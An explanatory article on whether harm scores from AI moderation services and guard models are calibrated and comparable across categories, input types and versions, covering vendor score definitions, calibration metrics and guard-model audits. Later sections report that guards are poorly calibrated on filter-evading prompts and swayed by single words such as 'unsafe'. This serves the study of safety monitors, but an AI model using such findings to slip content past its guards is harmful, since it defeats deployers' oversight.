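# Are severity scores from AI safety classifiers calibrated when inputs shift domain?

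## What does a severity score claim to measure?

A moderation classifier is a model that scores text or images for harmful content. Newspapers and social networks use them on comments and posts, and developers of AI products use them on chatbot prompts and replies. A guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard or Google's ShieldGemma, is a moderation classifier that is built on a language or vision-language model and screens another AI system's inputs and outputs. Some companies run moderation classifiers as online services, while others release guard models for anyone to download.

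The classifier returns a number or a level, usually one for each category of harm (hate, violence, self-harm and so on). The deployer, meaning whoever runs the application, chooses a threshold, and the application blocks or flags any item that scores at or above it. A miss is a harmful item that scores below the threshold, and a false alarm is a harmless item that scores at or above it. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, lists the ways deployers act on the result. Some automatically delete everything above the threshold. Others send only the items near the threshold to a person, or show the score to a moderator who decides. Deployers can also use sanctions other than deletion, such as age barriers, temporary holds and warning labels.

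All of this depends on the score meaning the same thing across domains, which are kinds of input such as chat messages, scanned pages and photos. A deployer might set a threshold after looking at a few hundred chat messages, then later let users upload documents without changing the threshold. To decide whether a 0.8 on a scanned letter should be treated the same as a 0.8 on a chat message, the deployer first needs to know what a 0.8 is supposed to mean. Vendors define it differently, even for products that do the same job.

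### Levels of severity

Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety provides the clearest example of a severity score, an output meant to measure how bad content is. It rates text from 0 to 7 in each of four categories: hate and fairness, sexual content, violence, and self-harm. Microsoft defines the levels by how much harm is expected if people see the content, with higher levels meaning more harm. For violence, level 0 covers violence-related words used in an everyday sense that would suit any audience, including children; Microsoft's example is a recommendation of toy water blasters. Level 4 includes threats, fantasies about hurting someone, moderately gory descriptions, and claims that victims of abuse deserved it. Level 7 covers text that praises or promotes extreme violence, or that radicalises and trains people on behalf of terrorist organisations.

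These levels only rank content. Nothing in the definitions makes a 6 twice as bad as a 3, so the average severity of a day's messages has no clear meaning. The definitions also combine several things, including the topic, the explicitness and the speaker's intent. In the hate category, level 2 is for favourable or protective remarks about an identity group, and level 3 is for stereotypes and prejudice. A deployer can ask for a shorter scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, which merges neighbouring levels in pairs (the image classifier offers only this scale). On the shorter scale, a 2 for hate may cover either a favourable remark about a group or a prejudiced one.

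A severity level also doesn't show how uncertain the rating is. A deployer sees the same 4 whether the passage is a clear case or could as easily have been rated a 2 or a 6.

Microsoft's Foundry platform, where companies deploy AI models, replaces the digits with the names safe, low, medium and high. Setting the threshold to "Low" flags everything of low severity and above, while setting it to "High" flags only high-severity content. Microsoft's table of these settings wrongly describes "Low" as the least restrictive and "High" as the most restrictive.

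### Confidence that a category is present

OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes thirteen categories, each with a score between 0 and 1 that represents the model's confidence that the input contains content in that category. The score indicates how likely the harm is to be present, not how severe it is.

In the guide's example, OpenAI ran a single frame from a war film through the classifier, which gave it about 0.86 for violence. That category covers any content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, so the score expresses fairly high confidence that the frame shows at least one of these, however severe. The frame could show a soldier falling in the far distance or a close view of a wound, and an obvious but trivial scuffle could well score higher than either. A separate category for graphic violence comes closer to measuring severity, and the frame scored about 0.38 there. But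 this score is also a confidence, and it means that the classifier rates the frame as probably not graphic, rather than as 38 per cent graphic.

Amazon's Bedrock platform makes the confusion easier, because its labels look like Microsoft's. Its filters sort each input and each response into NONE, LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH for every category. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, these are levels of confidence: a statement that gets HIGH for hate is very likely to be hateful, and how hateful it is remains open. The deployer then sets a filter strength for each category:

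| Filter strength | Confidence levels the filter blocks |
|---|---|
| None | nothing |
| Low | HIGH |
| Medium | HIGH, MEDIUM |
| High | HIGH, MEDIUM, LOW |

A stricter filter therefore also blocks content that the classifier flags with less confidence, which isn't necessarily milder. Even the weakest filter would block an unmistakable playground insult, while a veiled threat that the classifier flags with low confidence could pass every strength except the highest. Bedrock's settings are also easy to confuse with Microsoft's, because "High" blocks the most on Bedrock and the least on Foundry.

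### Google's two scores

Google's filters for its Gemini models can return separate scores for confidence and severity. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* defines probability as the model's confidence that content falls within a harm category, and severity as the degree of potential harm "should the content be harmful". The severity score therefore estimates potential harm on the assumption that the content is harmful. Google gives friendly insults and mild comic banter as examples of content with high probability and low severity, and medical or historical discussion that mentions violence as an example of content with low probability and high severity. Google's *Safety settings*, the guide for a different access route to the same models, compares two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might have a higher probability of being unsafe,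 but a reader may find the second more severe.

Google's *Safety and content filters* prints a sample output for a response that the filter blocked. Rounded to two decimals, the scores are these:

| Category | Probability | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | 0.95 (HIGH) | 0.43 (MEDIUM) |
| Sexually explicit | 0.23 (NEGLIGIBLE) | 0.09 (NEGLIGIBLE) |
| Harassment | 0.11 (NEGLIGIBLE) | 0.19 (NEGLIGIBLE) |
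| Hate speech | 0.11 (NEGLIGIBLE) | 0.28 (LOW) |

The dangerous-content rating caused the block. The classifier assigned a probability near 1 that the response belonged in that category and a middling score for potential harm. The other three rows are more instructive because ranking them by severity reverses their order by probability. Sexually explicit content has the highest probability of the three and the lowest severity, while hate speech has the lowest probability and the highest severity. Harassment is in the middle on both, though its probability is less than a thousandth above that of hate speech.

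The filter's method setting determines which scores it uses. Google's PROBABILITY method uses only the probability score. The SEVERITY method, the default on this route, uses both scores and blocks a response if either one reaches the chosen level. Suppose a deployer picks the strictest threshold, which blocks anything rated LOW or above, and a response has only the hate-speech scores from the table. The SEVERITY method would block it because its severity is LOW, but the PROBABILITY method would allow it. A deployer who cared about expected harm would want something closer to the product of the two scores, which is about 0.41 for dangerous content here and 0.03 for hate speech. Google does not combine them that way, and the product would only be a rule of thumb because the severity score has no unit.

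The same level name can stand for different values on the two scores. In a second sample on the same page, a probability of 0.72 and a severity of 0.31 both count as MEDIUM. Google's Agent Platform, its service for business customers, returns a severity score, but the Gemini Developer API returns only a probability level and blocks based on that. The settings menu in the Google Cloud console also uses only probability. A company that moves its application from one Google service to another can therefore lose the severity score while the model and the threshold names stay the same.

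### Scores read from a guard model's tokens

A downloadable guard model typically answers in words. It receives a safety policy and a message, and it writes "safe" or "unsafe". To get a score, the deployer has to look one step earlier. Before a language model writes a token (a word or a piece of one), it computes a raw value, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and these values determine how likely each token is to come next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, set out the usual method: take the logits of the two label words, ignore all the others, and rescale the pair so that they sum to one. With $z$ for the logit,

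$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

The score depends only on the gap between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits. A gap of 2 in favour of "unsafe" gives a score of 0.88, and a gap of 5 gives 0.993. The score doesn't show how much probability the model put on other tokens. A model that put 6 per cent of its probability on "unsafe", 2 per cent on "safe" and 92 per cent on other tokens would give a score of 0.75, the same as a model that put 75 per cent on "unsafe" and 25 per cent on "safe".

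Developers vary the recipe. Google's ShieldGemma Team (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, uses the words "Yes" and "No" as answers to the question whether a message violates a policy, and adds two adjustable constants:

$$\frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

Here $LL$ is the log-likelihood of the word, $T$ is a temperature that flattens the scores when it is above 1, and $\alpha$ pulls every score towards one half. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90 and "No" a probability of 0.05 for a message. With $T = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, the values the team used for its published results, the score is 0.95. With $T = 2$ it is 0.81. Changing the temperature doesn't change the ranking of messages, but a deployer with a threshold of 0.9 would block this message at $T = 1$ and pass it at $T = 2$. *Granite Guardian* (2024), IBM's report on its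 guard model, proposes adding up the probabilities of all the most likely tokens that contain "yes" or "no", regardless of capitals or spacing, before comparing the two totals. The score therefore depends on how it is calculated as well as on the model and the message.

The score measures how strongly the model prefers one label word to the other, after training on examples labelled safe or unsafe under a particular policy. This is a kind of confidence, and it reflects severity only to the extent that worse content is easier to recognise.

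Some developers advertise severity levels for their guard models. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes three "severity levels" called safe, controversial and unsafe. The controversial level is for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. The team split its training data in half and trained a strict model and a permissive model on each half by changing the proportion of safe to unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and items on which the two models disagreed were labelled controversial. Because this label records disagreement, mild harm that everyone agrees on has no level of its own, and a grave but disputed case can be labelled controversial.

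In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether guard models can serve as a severity scale. They assembled 4,000 test items, half prompts and half responses, and human annotators checked and corrected the items' labels on five tiers from benign to extreme. A strict platform would count everything above benign as unsafe, and a loose one only the top two tiers. For each guard model that answers safe or unsafe, the researchers picked a separate threshold for each degree of strictness. If the score tracked severity, raising the threshold should have been enough to serve the looser platform. But Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell by 19.2 per cent between the strict setting and the loose one. F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flagged items that are harmful.

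Some of that fall probably comes from the change in how many items count as unsafe. Benign items make up half of the benchmark and the other four tiers share the rest equally, so the share of unsafe items drops from 50 per cent under the strict definition to 25 per cent under the loose one. F1 tends to fall when harmful items become rarer, even if the classifier is no worse. The result is still evidence against using confidence as a measure of severity, though perhaps weaker evidence than the headline figure suggests. Ding and colleagues then trained a model, FlexGuard, to give a severity score from 0 to 100, with suggested thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose platforms. Severity isn't easy to determine, however. When they built the benchmark, a language model's first-draft labels agreed with the human annotators on 69.9 per cent of prompts and 63.2 per cent of responses.

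### What a single threshold takes for granted

A deployer who applies one rule, such as "block at 0.8", to everything assumes that scores are comparable across categories, input types and model versions. Vendors promise little of this comparability, and in places they warn against assuming it.

The assumption that equal scores mean the same thing enters most often when scores from different categories are combined. To compare five services on the same data, *Lost in Moderation* matched each service's categories to each dataset and took the highest score among them. ShieldGemma's developers did much the same to reduce several types of harm to one verdict. Taking the maximum makes sense only if 0.6 for harassment and 0.6 for dangerous content mean the same thing, but *Lost in Moderation* found that category definitions varied widely and that some services gave no clear definition. It also found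 that the services ranked hateful text above harmless text better than their decisions at fixed thresholds would suggest, and concluded that badly placed thresholds cause some of the errors. This is plausible but weakly supported, because the ranking measure it used, the area under the ROC curve, is usually higher than accuracy even at the best available threshold.

A single cutoff also doesn't suit every dataset, even within chat. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives results for its largest model on two sets of English prompts, Aegis and ToxicChat. Counting controversial prompts as unsafe rather than safe raises F1 from 76.0 to 91.4 on Aegis but lowers it from 82.8 to 68.9 on ToxicChat. The people who labelled the two sets evidently used different standards for what counts as unsafe.

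A score can lose its meaning when the type of input changes. Several of OpenAI's categories, including harassment, hate and sexual content involving minors, work only on text. OpenAI says the service returns 0 for these categories when a deployer sends an image without text. This 0 means the model did not check the image for those harms, whereas a score near 0 on a chat message means it found no sign of them. The output lists the input types behind each score, but a rule that uses only the score will treat an unchecked image as a clean one.

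Versions also change, often without the deployer doing anything. When OpenAI introduced its current moderation model in September 2024, it said in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that scores now more accurately represented the probability of a policy violation and would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". But OpenAI also cautions in its guide that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service, so policies that rely on the scores may need recalibration. Google does not change the filter for a Gemini model it has already released, though it may change the filter for the next model.

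The Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered since 2017, rates the "toxicity" of a comment from 0 to 1. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw defines toxicity partly by whether a comment is likely to make people leave a discussion, which is neither severity in Microsoft's sense nor confidence that a comment contains a listed harm. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service and concludes that the score doesn't correspond to any real-world quantity, including how common toxic comments are, how severe they are or how far human raters agree. Jigsaw had scaled the scores against a collection of comments that was half toxic, a proportion found in hardly any real comment section. Researchers nonetheless used thresholds such as 0.7 to label comments as toxic or not, often without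 reporting which threshold they chose.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every update. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts, unchanged, with a later version of the service. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number rated toxic fell by 49 per cent. A similar rescoring changed the order of the 37 language models on a public toxicity ranking.

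Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with migration, and no table converts a Perspective threshold of 0.7 into a Bedrock filter strength or a Microsoft level. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that successors can be compared against them.

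## What would it mean for such a score to be calibrated?

A classifier's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often people find harm when they check the messages. About 80 per cent of the messages scored at 0.8 turn out to be harmful, as do about 10 per cent of those scored at 0.1. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2014) gives the general condition that outcomes predicted with probability $p$ should occur in about a fraction $p$ of cases, for every $p$ that the model predicts. The condition applies to groups of messages, because a single message is either harmful or harmless and can't show whether 0.8 was the right score.

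Calibration is useful because it lets a deployer predict the results of a threshold without checking the blocked items. A deployer who blocks everything scored 0.8 or higher can expect at most a fifth of the blocked items to be false alarms.

The definition applies only to scores that can be read as probabilities. Liu and colleagues left commercial services out of their audit because those services' scores can't simply be read that way. But when a vendor says its scores represent probabilities, as OpenAI does, a calibration test is a fair check of the claim.

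### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To test calibration, an evaluator needs a set of items with both a score and a human verdict. The evaluator sorts the items into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and computes the average score and the share of harmful items in each. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average score. The points for a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal. If a point is above the diagonal, the scores in that bin understate harm, and if it is below, they overstate it.

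*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that the diagram doesn't show how many items are in each bin. One point may be based on ten items and the next on ten thousand. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) recommends plotting each point at the bin's average score instead of its midpoint. This matters in moderation, where most items are harmless and fall into the lowest bin. That bin's midpoint is 0.05, but its average score could easily be 0.001.

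The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between score and observed frequency, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert o_b - e_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of items in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of items, $o_b$ is the share of harmful items in the bin, and $e_b$ is the bin's average score. The table below shows the calculation for an invented test set of 1,000 chat messages, to which the classifier gives only four different scores.

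| Score | Messages | Harmful | Observed share | Gap | Added to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 60 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 380 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.06. Harm is more common than the score implies in every row, but the ECE doesn't show this because it is calculated from the size of each gap, regardless of direction.

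The ECE is also only an estimate. It depends on how the evaluator draws the bins, and chance usually pushes it above zero even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019), a paper on medical risk models, cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. If one page in 500 is harmful, an evaluator sampling at random would have to check about 100,000 pages to find 200 harmful ones.

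### Confidence in the label, or probability of harm

Papers use the name ECE for two quantities. Naeini and colleagues' version, used above, compares the predicted probability of harm with the share of items that are harmful. Guo and colleagues worked with models that choose among many classes, so their version compares the probability of the chosen class with how often that choice is correct. In their example, a model that makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should get 80 of them right. Under Guo's version, a moderation classifier that gives a message a 0.1 probability of harm has predicted "harmless" with a confidence of 0.9.

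The choice of convention changes the result for the invented messages. The first and last rows of the table now both have a confidence of 0.9. The classifier is right about 340 of the 400 messages it labels harmless and 380 of the 400 it labels harmful, so its accuracy is 720 out of 800, or exactly 0.90. The middle rows have a confidence of 0.7, and the classifier is right about 140 of those 200 messages, or exactly 0.70. The scores understate harm everywhere, but the ECE is now zero because the classifier's overconfidence in its "harmless" labels cancels out its underconfidence in its "harmful" labels. Lane gives this kind of cancelling as the reason checking each class separately is a stricter test.

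If the bins are symmetrical around 0.5 and have a boundary there, switching from probability of harm to confidence in the label can't raise the expected calibration error (ECE) and may lower it. A low ECE for label confidence is therefore weaker evidence of calibration than the same figure for probability of harm. Label confidence is also based on a verdict threshold of 0.5, whereas a deployer may block at 0.2 or 0.9.

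Liu and colleagues use confidence in the label, as does Hu (2026) in *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark of language models used as moderators. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) uses predicted probability to test detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text to hijack a language model. These studies' ECE figures can't be compared directly.

### Accuracy and ranking

A classifier can be well calibrated and still make inaccurate decisions or rank items poorly. Accuracy is the share of correct decisions at a particular threshold. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, treat decisions, orderings and the sizes of scores as separate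 kinds of information, each with its own measures.

Halving every score from a calibrated classifier, for example, leaves the order and the AUROC unchanged but ruins the calibration. Conversely, a classifier could give every item the base rate, which is the share of harmful items in the whole domain. If 30 per cent of messages are harmful and every message scores 0.3, calibration is perfect, but the AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate the harmful messages from the rest.

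Van Calster and colleagues give a medical example of the effects of poor calibration. A study of two million British patients compared two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The models ranked patients about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20 per cent, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and Framingham would select 206. Moderation thresholds work the same way, so a deployer can't infer from a good AUROC how much content a threshold of 0.8 will block.

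### How a low ECE can hide every miss

Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 scanned pages, of which 20 are harmful, and scores every page at 0.01. All the pages fall into one bin, with an average score of 0.01 and an observed frequency of 0.002, so the ECE is 0.008, which is excellent by the usual standards. Yet any threshold above 0.01 lets all 20 harmful pages through, while accuracy is 99.8 per cent. Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the largest gap in any bin when the stakes are high, but with only one bin, that gap is also 0.008. The AUROC is 0.5, which does show that the scores fail to separate harmful pages from harmless ones.

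The misses improve the ECE in this example. If the 20 pages had been harmless, the ECE would have been 0.010. If 100 pages had been harmful, it would have been exactly zero, even though the classifier would have missed all 100. A score of 0.01 would then match the collection's overall rate of harm, but it wouldn't help anyone find the harmful pages.

Biswas proved a general limit on how much such failures can affect the ECE. It is easiest to see if the formula is rewritten with $p_i$ for the score of item $i$ and $y_i$ for the verdict, 1 if the item is harmful and 0 if it isn't:

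$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{b}\Bigl|\sum_{i \in b}(p_i - y_i)\Bigr|$$

Changing one item from harmless to harmful changes one inner sum by 1 and the ECE by at most $1/N$. So $m$ confident misses (harmful items that the classifier scores as almost certainly harmless) can add at most $m/N$ to the ECE. For the scanned pages, that limit is 0.002. The limit shrinks towards zero as more harmless pages arrive, even though the classifier still misses the same harmful pages with the same confidence.

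The Brier score, the average squared difference between score and verdict, has the same weakness and is about 0.002 for these pages. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) warns that scores for rare events barely affect the Brier score, so it can favour naive systems.

Biswas addresses this by measuring the error on harmful items alone. Every harmful item has a verdict of 1, so the error is the average of $1 - p_i$ over those items. For the 20 harmful pages it is 0.99. Biswas found a similar contrast in a real detector, which had an ordinary ECE of 0.062 but an error of 0.907 on attacks alone.

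Prati and Johari credit the idea of separating the classes to Wallace and Dahabreh, who split the Brier score by class in 2012. Prati and Johari also prove that, within a family of Brier-type measures, the ones that don't change with the base rate are exactly those that depend only on the separate errors for each class. An evaluator can therefore measure the error on a test set that is half harmful and apply it to a domain where one page in 500 is harmful, as long as the harmful items are of the same kind.

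Error on harmful items doesn't measure calibration. If a classifier scores 100 messages at 0.8 and 80 of them are harmful, it is perfectly calibrated, but each of the 80 counts as an error of 0.2. A classifier that scored all 100 at 1 would have no error on this measure, even though 20 of them aren't harmful. *Reviving Threshold-Moving* (2016) warns that the Brier score for the rarer class can mislead in the same way.

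Weather and economic forecasters face the same problem when the public judges them only after disasters. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated a forecaster who made the best use of the available information and an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over all outcomes, the good forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. On the largest 5 per cent of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12.

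The error on harmful items should therefore always appear next to the error on harmless ones. Hu reports both. In the benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B had a calibration error of only 0.030 on harmful items but 0.730 on harmless ones, because it flagged nearly everything.

### Testing a severity level

None of this applies directly to a severity score such as Microsoft's, because a level of 4 can't be compared with a frequency. But Lerch and colleagues describe a similar condition for forecasts of quantities, which is that the mean or median outcome among all cases with the same forecast should equal that forecast. For severity, an evaluator could collect the items the classifier rated 4, ask trained raters to grade them by the same definitions without seeing the classifier's rating, and check whether their median rating is 4. The median is safer than the mean here because the levels only rank content.

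The spread of the ratings also matters. A set of items rated anywhere from 0 to 7 can have the same median as a set rated almost entirely 4, but a deployer can infer much less from the level about the first set. An evaluator can keep this information by turning the scale into yes-or-no questions, such as whether raters put an item at 4 or higher. If a classifier gives a probability for each level, the evaluator can calculate an ordinary ECE for each question. If it gives only the level, the evaluator can still report the share of items the classifier put at level 4 that raters put at 4 or higher.

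*Classifying Phonotrauma Severity from Vocal Fold Images with Soft Ordinal Regression* (2025), which grades damage to the vocal folds, uses two measures of agreement for ordered grades. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the model's grade and the clinicians' grade. Quadratic weighted kappa squares the distances, so that large errors count for more, and compares the result with what randomly pairing the two sets of grades would produce. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

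Kappa can be fairly high even when the threshold is badly placed. Suppose raters put 100 pages at each of Microsoft's four coarser levels, 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the classifier grades the pages at 0 correctly and all the others one step too low. The average squared distance is 0.75 steps, against 2.5 for random pairing, so kappa is 0.70. A deployer who blocks pages graded at level 4 or above would still miss every page the raters put at 4, which is half of those that should be blocked. Kappa also depends on the mix of severities in the sample. If almost everything is at level 0, random pairing already gives small distances, so kappas from two domains aren't directly comparable.

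A more direct test of whether a level means the same thing in two domains is to take chat messages and scanned pages that the classifier put at level 4, shuffle them together and give them to the same raters. Suppose the ratings come out like this:

| Items the classifier put at level 4 | Rated 2 | Rated 4 | Rated 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Scanned pages | 10% | 45% | 45% |

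The median is 4 in both domains, but the share of items that raters consider highly severe is more than twice as large for scanned pages as for chat messages. The earth mover's distance, the average number of steps ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, is 0.35. A deployer who blocks only at level 6 would let all of these items through, and the scanned pages would be worse than the chat messages.

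### When the raters disagree

All these tests treat the human verdict as correct, but raters often disagree about harm. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) show in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that the usual majority vote can make a classifier look miscalibrated even when its scores match the share of raters who chose each label. Suppose 60 of 100 raters call a message harmful, the classifier scores it at 0.6, and the same is true of every message in a group. The majority verdict is "harmful" every time, so the observed frequency is 1 and the gap is 0.4.

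Baan and colleagues tested this on about 1,500 sentence pairs, each with 100 human judgements of whether one sentence follows from the other. A hypothetical classifier that reproduced the raters' distribution exactly had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25, worse than a real model's 0.14. After a standard adjustment, the real model's ECE fell to 0.03, but its average distance from the raters' distribution fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The pairs were chosen because earlier raters disagreed on them, so the effect would probably be smaller on an ordinary moderation dataset. Baan and colleagues recommend comparing the model's probabilities with the raters' distribution for each item.

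*Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (Leznik, 2026) keeps the bins but replaces each yes-or-no label with a probability, such as the share of raters who call the item harmful. In Leznik's simulation, a model with exactly the right probabilities had an ordinary ECE of about 0.115 when a cutoff turned those probabilities into yes-or-no labels, and more data didn't reduce it. Leznik also claims that ECE favours overconfident models whenever there is real uncertainty, but this is too broad. If each label comes from one randomly chosen rater, the ordinary ECE of a model with the right probabilities approaches zero as the sample grows, as Leznik's derivation shows. An evaluator with only one rater per item can therefore still use ECE, as long as the raters are assigned at random.

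Another approach is to model the raters themselves. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, had 11,143 crowd workers answer ten graded questions about 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. They combined the answers with a Rasch model, a method from educational testing that puts the ability of students and the difficulty of questions on one scale:

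$$\log\frac{p_{nijk}}{p_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log-odds that, on question $i$, rater $j$ gives comment $n$ label $k$ rather than the label below it. On the right, $\theta_n$ is how hateful the comment is, $\delta_i$ is how hard it is to get a high label on the question, $\tau_k$ is how hard it is to reach label $k$ from the one below, and $\alpha_j$ is the rater's reluctance to give high labels. If one rater is equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring labels, a rater whose $\alpha$ is one unit higher will choose the upper label about 27 per cent of the time.

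The result is a hate score adjusted for who did the rating. Its units are log-odds, so a difference of one unit means the same anywhere on the scale. Kennedy and colleagues proposed eight levels, from supportive speech to calls for genocide, but the scores were reliable enough to distinguish only five or six. This is some reason to doubt that raters could reliably tell apart all eight levels of a scale like Microsoft's.

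The model also changes the standard for good rating from agreement to consistency, because raters with different values of $\alpha$ should disagree. Agreement doesn't rule out bias, since raters can share a mistaken view. Each worker rated six comments from a common reference set and 20 others, which helped link the raters. A similar design could put chat messages and scanned pages on one scale, though the existing scale is based on social media comments and raters in the United States.

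A single $\alpha$ for each rater can represent someone who is stricter about everything, but not two raters who take turns being the stricter one from one comment to the next. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026), which reuses Kennedy and colleagues' data along with two other datasets, gives reason to think this happens. One comment in its offensive-language data criticises men for calling their girlfriends insulting names. On a scale from 0 (not offensive) to 2 (offensive), five raters gave it 0, 0, 0, 2 and 2. Some seem to have reacted to the quoted insults and others to the point of the comment. The average of 0.8 is close to the middle rating, "maybe", which none of them chose.

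Zhang and Çöltekin measure such splits with an opposition index, $2 \cdot \min(P_{\text{low}}, P_{\text{high}}) \cdot (1 - P_{\text{mid}})$, where the $P$ terms are the shares of raters at the bottom, top and middle of the scale. The index is 0.8 for this comment and would be 1 for an even split between the extremes. They also trained models to predict from the text how much raters would disagree. Predicted and actual disagreement had correlations of 0.29 to 0.45 across the three datasets, and the models often underestimated disagreement in the most divided cases. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a model to identify which items need extra raters, and has to collect several ratings per item in each domain.

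## How well calibrated are the scores on chat text?

Guard models tend to be overconfident on chat text. Two comparisons together cover more than a dozen of them. Each model's average expected calibration error (ECE) fell between 0.09 and 0.29, and a single model's error was often several times larger on one set of messages than on another. Researchers know far less about commercial services. OpenAI describes its scores as calibrated, but its published evaluations don't measure calibration, and no outsider appears to have done so.

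### The first broad audit

Liu and colleagues published the first broad audit in October 2024. They tested nine guard models on twelve public datasets of user prompts and chatbot responses. The models date from 2023 or 2024, so the results are a baseline for newer guards but don't describe them.

The best average ECE on prompts was 0.144, from a model called WildGuard, and the worst was 0.285, from the original Llama Guard. On responses, the best average was 0.114. Liu and colleagues note that an ECE above 0.10 usually counts as poor calibration, so even the best models failed that standard. The averages also hide a lot of variation between sets of prompts:

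| Prompts | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.090 | 0.139 | 0.338 |
| ToxicChat | 0.110 | 0.145 | 0.198 |
| Aegis | 0.296 | 0.334 | 0.120 |
| XSTest | 0.205 | 0.139 | 0.050 |
| HarmBench | 0.681 | 0.088 | 0.063 |

Of the three models, Llama Guard has the lowest error on the OpenAI set and by far the highest on HarmBench, at 0.681. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, so an error that large is possible only if the model labelled many of them safe with high confidence. A deployer who tested Llama Guard only on the OpenAI set would not have found this problem.

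On one set of test prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with over 90 per cent confidence. Most scores were therefore below 0.1 or above 0.9, so moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would change few decisions. Guards that reason before they answer can produce even more extreme scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports one with 99.8 per cent of its scores at 0 or 1.

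Calibration was also poor on prompts written to evade filters, where WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 per cent but an ECE of 0.349.

Calibration even varied with the chatbot that wrote the response. When Liu and colleagues grouped responses to such prompts by chatbot, Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 0.058 for Qwen and 0.394 for Zephyr. Small samples inflate ECE, which may explain some of this gap. Still, a deployer who replaces one chatbot with another shouldn't assume that the guard's scores will be as well calibrated as before.

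### Scores that depend on single words

To look for causes, Liu and colleagues tested the guards on prompts with almost no content. When the prompt was a single space, the probability of "safe" ranged from 29 per cent for one model to 99.5 per cent for WildGuard. When the prompt was just the word "unsafe", that probability dropped from 90.5 to 53.1 per cent for Llama Guard 3 and from 75.5 to 18.2 per cent for the original Llama Guard. The word alone is harmless, so the models seem to have learned to treat certain words as evidence of harm.

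In a second test, three versions of Llama Guard were told to judge only the chatbot's response, which had been replaced with a space. A blank response is harmless whatever the user asked for, but the prompt still affected the scores. The average probability of "safe" was about 63 per cent after safe prompts and between 16 and 29 per cent after unsafe ones.

Wording affects scores for ordinary sentences too. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) report that a guard gave two polite refusals very different probabilities of being safe: 0.98 for "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and 0.41 for "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations". The second refusal contains the word "unsafe", which fits Liu and colleagues' result.

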